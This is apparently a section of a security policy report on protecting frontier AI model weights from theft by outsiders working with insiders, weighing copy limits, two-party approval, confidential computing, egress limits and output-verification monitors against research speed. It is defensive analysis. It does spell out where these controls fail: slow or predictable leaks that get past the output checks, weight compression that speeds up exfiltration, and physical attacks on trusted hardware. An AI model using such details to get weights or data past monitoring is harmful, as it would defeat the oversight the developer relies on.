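A control lengthens a combined campaign only if it still works when an insider with authorized access is helping the thieves. A locked door does little to stop an insider with the key, but a door that needs two people's keys forces the thieves to find a second key holder. Other controls slow a step that no employee can speed up, such as sending terabytes through a low-bandwidth connection.

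### Fewer copies and fewer people

Each full copy of the weights gives thieves another chance. Suppose they have a 1% chance each year of reaching any one copy, independently of the others. With 20 copies, their chance of reaching at least one is 18%, but with three copies it is 3%. RAND considers it critical to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, partly because many other controls depend on this. For example, an egress limit at one data centre does not protect a copy in another.

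An insider may know about copies of the weights that the security team has forgotten, such as one left over from an old experiment. The developer therefore has to keep looking for stray copies as well as banning them. RAND recommends monitoring copies across the whole network from SL2 upwards.

Developers can also reduce the number of people with access to the file by giving most researchers a narrow software interface instead. An employee who can use only the interface cannot supply a readable copy, so the outside team has to get past the interface or recruit one of the few people who maintain it, and either takes time. But some research, such as the study of individual weights, may not fit a fixed interface, so those researchers have to wait for an exception or a new feature.

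### Separate projects

A company with five models and 200 trusted researchers could give all of them access to every model, or split them into five teams of 40 with one model each. If 0.5% of staff are compromised, the rate Dean assumed, the split reduces the chance a compromised insider can reach a particular model from 63% to 18%. But the chance that one can reach at least one of the five models is still 63%, because the company employs the same 200 people. Separation helps most when one model is much more valuable than the rest and has a small team.

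When projects are kept separate, thieves whose insider works on the wrong one must get access to the right one or recruit another insider. Separation protects less against people who run shared systems, since their work often gives them access to every project. Staff who change teams can also build up access to several projects unless somebody removes their old permissions. Separation also slows researchers down, because teams repeat each other's work and can't easily help one another.

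### Two approvers

Under two-party authorisation, an employee who wants to do something sensitive with the weights needs a colleague's approval. If 0.5% of staff are compromised, independently of one another, both people are compromised in one pair in 40,000 (0.005 × 0.005). In theory, the rule makes the risk 200 times smaller.

A combined campaign doesn't need two disloyal employees, though. If outside hackers can take over the second approver's account 10% of the time, a compromised employee can get a false approval in 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.05% of pairs, or one in 2,000. That is twenty times as many as before. Requiring a second approver still cuts the risk by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of 200 in the first calculation. The 10% is invented, and an insider might raise the hackers' success rate by telling them whose account they need.

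An honest approver can also make a mistake. If colleagues approve a plausible but false request 20% of the time, the figure is 0.1%, forty times the original. An approver who gets dozens of requests a day will probably check each one less carefully, so a developer may make approvals more reliable by cutting unnecessary requests.

Who picks the approver also matters. Among 100 people with access, there is a 9% chance that at least two are compromised. If staff can choose their own approver, two compromised people who know about each other can approve each other's requests every time. If the system picks one of the other 99 people at random, an insider with one ally gets that ally about 1% of the time. The system should also report repeated or cancelled requests, since each new request gives the insider another chance of getting the ally.

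The main drawback is waiting. If 200 researchers each make two requests a week and a proper review takes ten minutes, approvers spend about 67 hours a week on reviews, almost two full-time jobs. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a developer might reserve the rule for copying or moving weights and exempt routine experiments.

### Layers that fail together

The same problem affects whole security systems. RAND recommends two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all the layers fail together one time in 100 at SL3, one in 10,000 at SL4 and one in 100 million at SL5.

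Now suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that a single event defeats every layer at once, perhaps because one administrator manages them all. The probability that every layer fails is then 1.1% with two layers, 0.11% with four and 0.10% with eight. Going from four layers to eight hardly helps, so a developer with four would gain more by making sure that no single person or account controls them all.

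### Confidential computing

Confidential computing acts on the third staging step, obtaining a readable copy. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a recent system in which the hardware encrypts the main processor's memory, with keys that the host's operator never has, and the links to and between the AI chips. Before the system releases the keys for a session, the model's owner can check remotely that the protection is genuine.

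This makes a cloud provider's software administrator much less valuable to recruit. Researchers may find it less convenient, especially under the SL5 draft, which would let only tested and signed software run beside the weights. They could then have to wait for approval before each new experiment.

Physical access is the main weakness of trusted execution environments. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on the versions built into server processors. According to SecurityWeek, the attack requires physical access to the machine, works against both Intel's and AMD's protection, and can also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites three such physical attacks presented at the same security conference in 2025 and 2026.

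The chipmakers don't dispute the result. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack succeeded. AMD plans no fix because the technology wasn't designed to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) also considers physical attacks out of scope.

That may be a reasonable limit for a chipmaker, but it leaves a gap that a combined campaign could exploit. A data centre technician may be able to reach the machine but lack the skill for such an attack, which outside specialists without access could supply. The published attacks are strong evidence that the weakness is real, but they don't show how long the work would take in a guarded building with a colleague watching. Escorts and inspections therefore remain important even when the chips encrypt everything.

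### Egress limits

RAND's experts had a heated debate about egress limits, which act on the fourth step, moving the copy out. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and need not significantly restrict legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

Both sides could be right about different products. Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user of a text service receives 240,000 bits a day, or about ten pages. One image a day raises this to 12 million bits, and half an hour each of audio and video raises it to 9 billion. A limit that allows video therefore has to be nearly 40,000 times looser than one for text alone. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from the ones that send finished images, sound and video to users, so that the strictest limit can apply to the servers that hold the language model's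 weights.

Under Brown and colleagues' highest assumptions about how much outgoing traffic thieves could use, the thieves would need more than 16 years to send out a model with 1.8 trillion weights through a text service, and about four months through a service that also sends images. If they could compress the model to a thirty-second of its size, they would need about six months through the text service and about four days through the other.

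It is uncertain whether thieves could compress a frontier model that much and still have something useful. In their best test, Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights sixteenfold and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. When they compressed a model with 7 billion weights roughly tenfold, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although they retrained it on only a twentieth as much text.

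Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, because they lacked the resources to evaluate that model fully. The highest compression ratios are therefore still conjecture, but a developer should expect thieves to shrink the file and should leave some margin when setting its limit.

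The same team's attempts to make weights harder to compress raised the thieves' cost by only 3–10%. The team also tested a scheme that keeps rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, and found that an attacker could largely undo the rearrangement.

Rinberg and colleagues propose a different way to tighten the limit. The most capable model would only answer questions from a weaker model, with each answer limited to a small, fixed number of bits, and the weaker model would write the text that users see. Very little data would then need to leave the servers that hold the valuable weights. However, users would have to accept text from the weaker model, and researchers who need long outputs from the best model would need another arrangement.

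Since an egress limit cannot stop an insider with a storage device, it has to go together with searches and restrictions on devices.

### Checking what the model sends out

A service that answers customers must keep at least one connection open, and thieves who control its servers could hide pieces of the weights in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a way to check for this. A language model uses random numbers to choose its tokens. If the developer records the seed, the value used to generate those numbers, a separate trusted server can recompute a random sample of the answers and check whether the tokens match.

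Uncompromised servers don't always reproduce a text exactly, because tiny rounding differences can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues therefore estimate how likely it is that rounding caused each mismatch. Thieves who want to stay unnoticed can hide data only in mismatches that rounding could plausibly explain, which limits how much they can send.

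The team tested the method on four open models, the largest with 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations. On the largest model, it cut the data that thieves could hide to less than 0.5% of the possible amount, which would slow them down at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% figure is a calculated upper limit, not the result of a trial against real attackers.

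The checks take little research time because they run afterwards on separate machines. Checking an answer also takes less computing power than writing it, since the model can process a finished answer in one pass. If it takes a third as much, a developer that checks 1% of its answers uses about 0.3% more computing power.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give their rate as less than 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, an honest 500-token answer has about a 99% chance of at least one false alarm at the higher rate and a 5% chance at the lower one. Even at the lower rate, checking 100,000 such answers a day would wrongly flag about 5,000 of them. An insider whose tampering set off a real alarm could easily pass it off as another false alarm.

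The earlier method classifies single tokens and leaves each developer to decide how to combine the suspicious ones into an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a simple rule that raises the alarm at the first token the method classes as dangerous. Over runs of 250 answers, the rule flagged at least 98% of harmless runs on every model and missed every run with one type of leak. Because they chose the rule, its failure doesn't discredit the earlier method, but it does show that a method can score well on single tokens without yet providing a usable alarm.

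Their own test gathers evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1, which rises when an answer contains a difference that is unusual for that model and can fall when it does not. The score works like the money of someone who starts with one dollar and keeps betting that the server is dishonest. If the server is honest, the odds give the bettor no advantage, and the chance of ever reaching 200 dollars is at most 1 in 200, however long they play. The test raises the alarm at a score of 200, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5%. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring what is normal.

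The experiments covered four models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. When the attacker could not predict the server's random choices, the test caught the leak in all 1,000 simulated runs for each model, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The test did much worse against an attacker who could predict those choices. At the fastest leak rate, it caught the leak in every run on two of the models, but in at most 1.7% of runs on the other two, which produce more innocent differences.

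The leaks it missed were slow. At 0.03 bits per token, sending a two-terabyte model would take more than 500 trillion tokens. A company that produces a terabyte of text a day, at about four bytes per token, would need almost six years to produce that many. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, so output checks and egress limits cannot protect small secrets such as keys.

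An insider could do more damage to the checks. Both methods need a trusted server to generate the answers again, and the original design also works only if nobody can alter the logs or predict which answers the developer will check. The newer test needs a baseline of normal traffic from before the server is compromised. If a disloyal administrator controls any of these parts, the mathematical guarantees no longer apply.

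### Marking each copy

Few controls affect the fifth step, running the stolen model, because it happens on the thieves' own computers. A developer can at least mark its copies to trace a leak, as Mistral did. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit record of time and place in one layer of a small model. The record took a tenth of a second to compute and remained fully readable after further training. They did not test whether someone could remove it on purpose.

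Marks work best if few people can reach each copy, since a mark that points to 300 people isn't much help.

### Monitoring by a separate team

Monitoring can cover every step inside the company, but an alarm is of little use if the person who triggers it can switch it off, so it is safer for people outside the monitored team to run the monitoring and keep the logs. RAND recommends manual and automated monitoring of sensitive work with weights at SL3, and hardware protection for the logs at SL4.

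In the worked example, thieves with an insider have a 32% chance of success under the looser egress limit and a 5% daily chance of discovery during the transfer. If there is a one in five chance that the insider can silence the alarms during the transfer, the thieves' overall chance of success rises to 41%.

Members of a separate team know less about the research, so they may investigate harmless experiments or accept a false explanation. They also need broad access, which makes them attractive recruits, so somebody has to watch them too. Decoys, which RAND recommends from SL3, help make up for the team's limited knowledge of the research. An alarm from a fake weights file is easy to interpret because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. Decoys work against insiders only if very few people know which files are fake.

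Researchers lose time explaining unusual work, but much less than they lose waiting for permission. A developer can test the monitoring by attacking it. RAND's SL3 includes tests with simulated insiders, and SL4 adds automated and manual attempts to steal the weights.

### Vetting, support and safe reporting

Vetting can stop a campaign before it starts, while staff support helps keep employees from turning against the company after they are hired. An employee who can get help with debts, threats or a dispute with a manager has less reason to listen to an outsider, and the company is more likely to hear about the problem early.

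Recruitment is riskier for thieves when staff can safely report being approached. A single report was enough to end the plot against Tesla. Safe reporting helps more when two people must approve access and the thieves have to contact both. If training and trust raise each person's chance of reporting an approach from the worked example's 30% to 50%, the thieves' chance of avoiding a report falls from 49% to 25%.

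Employees need to know that they can report an approach from an outsider without going through their manager, and that they won't lose their jobs for reporting late or admitting a mistake. Otherwise the people who are easiest to pressure have the strongest reason to keep quiet. RAND notes that outsiders may lie about who they are and what they want, so staff should be able to report a request that merely seems odd. At SL5, RAND also recommends personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material, which could help against threats.

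These measures take little research time, but colleagues may use a reporting channel to pursue grudges, and a promise of leniency could protect someone who did serious harm. Investigators therefore need enough independence to dismiss weak accusations as well as pursue strong ones.

### What RAND recommends at SL3, SL4 and SL5

Each RAND level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table shows the additions that matter most against a combined campaign.

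| Area | SL3 adds | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage | A completely isolated network, except for production use |
| Access | Narrow software interfaces; multiparty approval | Specialised hardware for all external interfaces | Supervision of everyone with physical access |
| Weights in use | No major addition | Confidential computing, when available | Stronger protection against leaks through timing and other side effects |
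| Outgoing data | Limits on use with the same credentials | Output limits enforced by hardware | Strict limits on all outside connections |
| Monitoring and testing | Automated and manual monitoring; decoys; simulated insiders | Hardware-protected logs; trial thefts | Routine, rigorous device inspections |
| Staff | Insider-threat programme; risk reporting | Advanced programme; occasional integrity tests | Personal protection for key people |
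| Independent layers | Two | Four | Eight |

A company can introduce most of the SL3 measures by itself. SL4 depends more on hardware, because at that level RAND does not trust software alone at the most critical points, and some SL4 measures may require developers to change how they set up data centres. Confidential computing, the main missing technology in 2024, is now available, but the physical attacks show that it cannot replace guards and inspections.

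According to RAND, a developer will probably need help from the national security community to achieve SL5. One SL5 measure is protection equal to what the US government requires for some of its most secret information. Serving customers at this level would also take more research. RAND suggests special devices that would run a model without ever releasing its weights, much as existing security modules use encryption keys without revealing them. RAND left out of SL5 any measures that would need novel research or might prove impossible, so the level is meant to be achievable through difficult engineering.

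The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2, but they differed more as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which matter most. The levels are therefore more useful for checking whether measures are missing than for choosing which to buy. A developer that can afford only a few SL4 measures has to decide for itself which would delay the thieves longest.

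### Nationality, surveillance and research speed

The case for vetting by nationality is that a state can put more pressure on its own citizens, especially if they have relatives at home. RAND cites reports of Chinese threats and coercion against exiles and others around the world. But nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. Three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were born in the United States. A broad ban would also deprive American companies of a large part of their AI talent, because so many of their researchers come from abroad.

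Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees come from a rival state, and 1% of them are compromised, compared with 0.1% of their colleagues. On average, the company has one compromised employee in the smaller group and 0.9 in the larger one. Banning employees from that state would reduce the chance of having at least one compromised employee from 85% to 59%, but the company would lose 99 loyal people for every compromised one. The tenfold difference in risk is a generous assumption in favor of the ban.

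US law generally bars employers from discriminating by national origin, with some exceptions for national security. It is fairer to assess each person's exposure to pressure and apply the same controls to everyone with the same access. RAND's SL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters the most sensitive areas. Uniform controls also cover disloyal citizens, whom a nationality rule would miss.

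Monitoring raises a similar conflict. Close monitoring of systems that hold weights is fairly easy to defend, because it affects only the staff who use them and RAND recommends telling employees about it. Surveillance of employees' messages and private lives might reveal a grievance or a secret contact sooner, but it could also create grievances and discourage staff from criticising the company or reporting misconduct.

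It would also accuse many innocent people. Suppose five of 1,000 employees are compromised, and a system flags 80% of disloyal staff but only 2% of loyal staff. It will flag about four insiders and 20 loyal employees, so five out of six flags will be wrong. This may be acceptable if a flag leads to a quiet check of access logs, but not if people lose their jobs or visas because of it.

Lost research speed is the hardest drawback to judge. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and gave very different estimates of both the drawbacks and the benefits. Slowing down may cause a developer to fall behind a less careful rival, but the theft of its best model may give a rival months of progress at once.

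Suppose strict controls slow research by 10%, or about five weeks a year, and a theft would make the developer lose a six-month lead. The controls then save as much time as they take, on average, if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points, since a fifth of 26 weeks is also about five weeks. If they reduce it by only five points, the developer loses more time than it saves. This calculation leaves out the risk to the public if thieves misuse a stolen model, so a level of protection that makes sense for the company may still be too low for everyone else.

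### Controls by staging step

| Step | Control | Remaining weakness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn where the weights are | Fewer copies; separate projects | Insiders may know of forgotten copies; some staff work across projects | Expert judgement |
| Reach them | Fewer people with access; two-party authorisation | An insider and a hijacked account can get past the rule together | Expert judgement and illustrative calculations |
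| Obtain a readable copy | Confidential computing | Physical access to the machine | Strong evidence of the weakness from several published attacks |
| Move it out | Egress limits | Compression; physical removal | Sound arithmetic; compression tests on small models |
| Move it out | Checks on model outputs | Slow leaks; disloyal administrators | Tests on open models, with simulated attacks |
| Run it | Marks in the weights | They trace a theft but do not stop it | One test on a small model |
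| Steps inside the company | Monitoring by a separate team | Insiders on that team; false alarms | Expert judgement |
| Before and throughout | Vetting, support and safe reporting | Loyal staff can turn later; some approaches go unreported | Expert judgement and individual cases |
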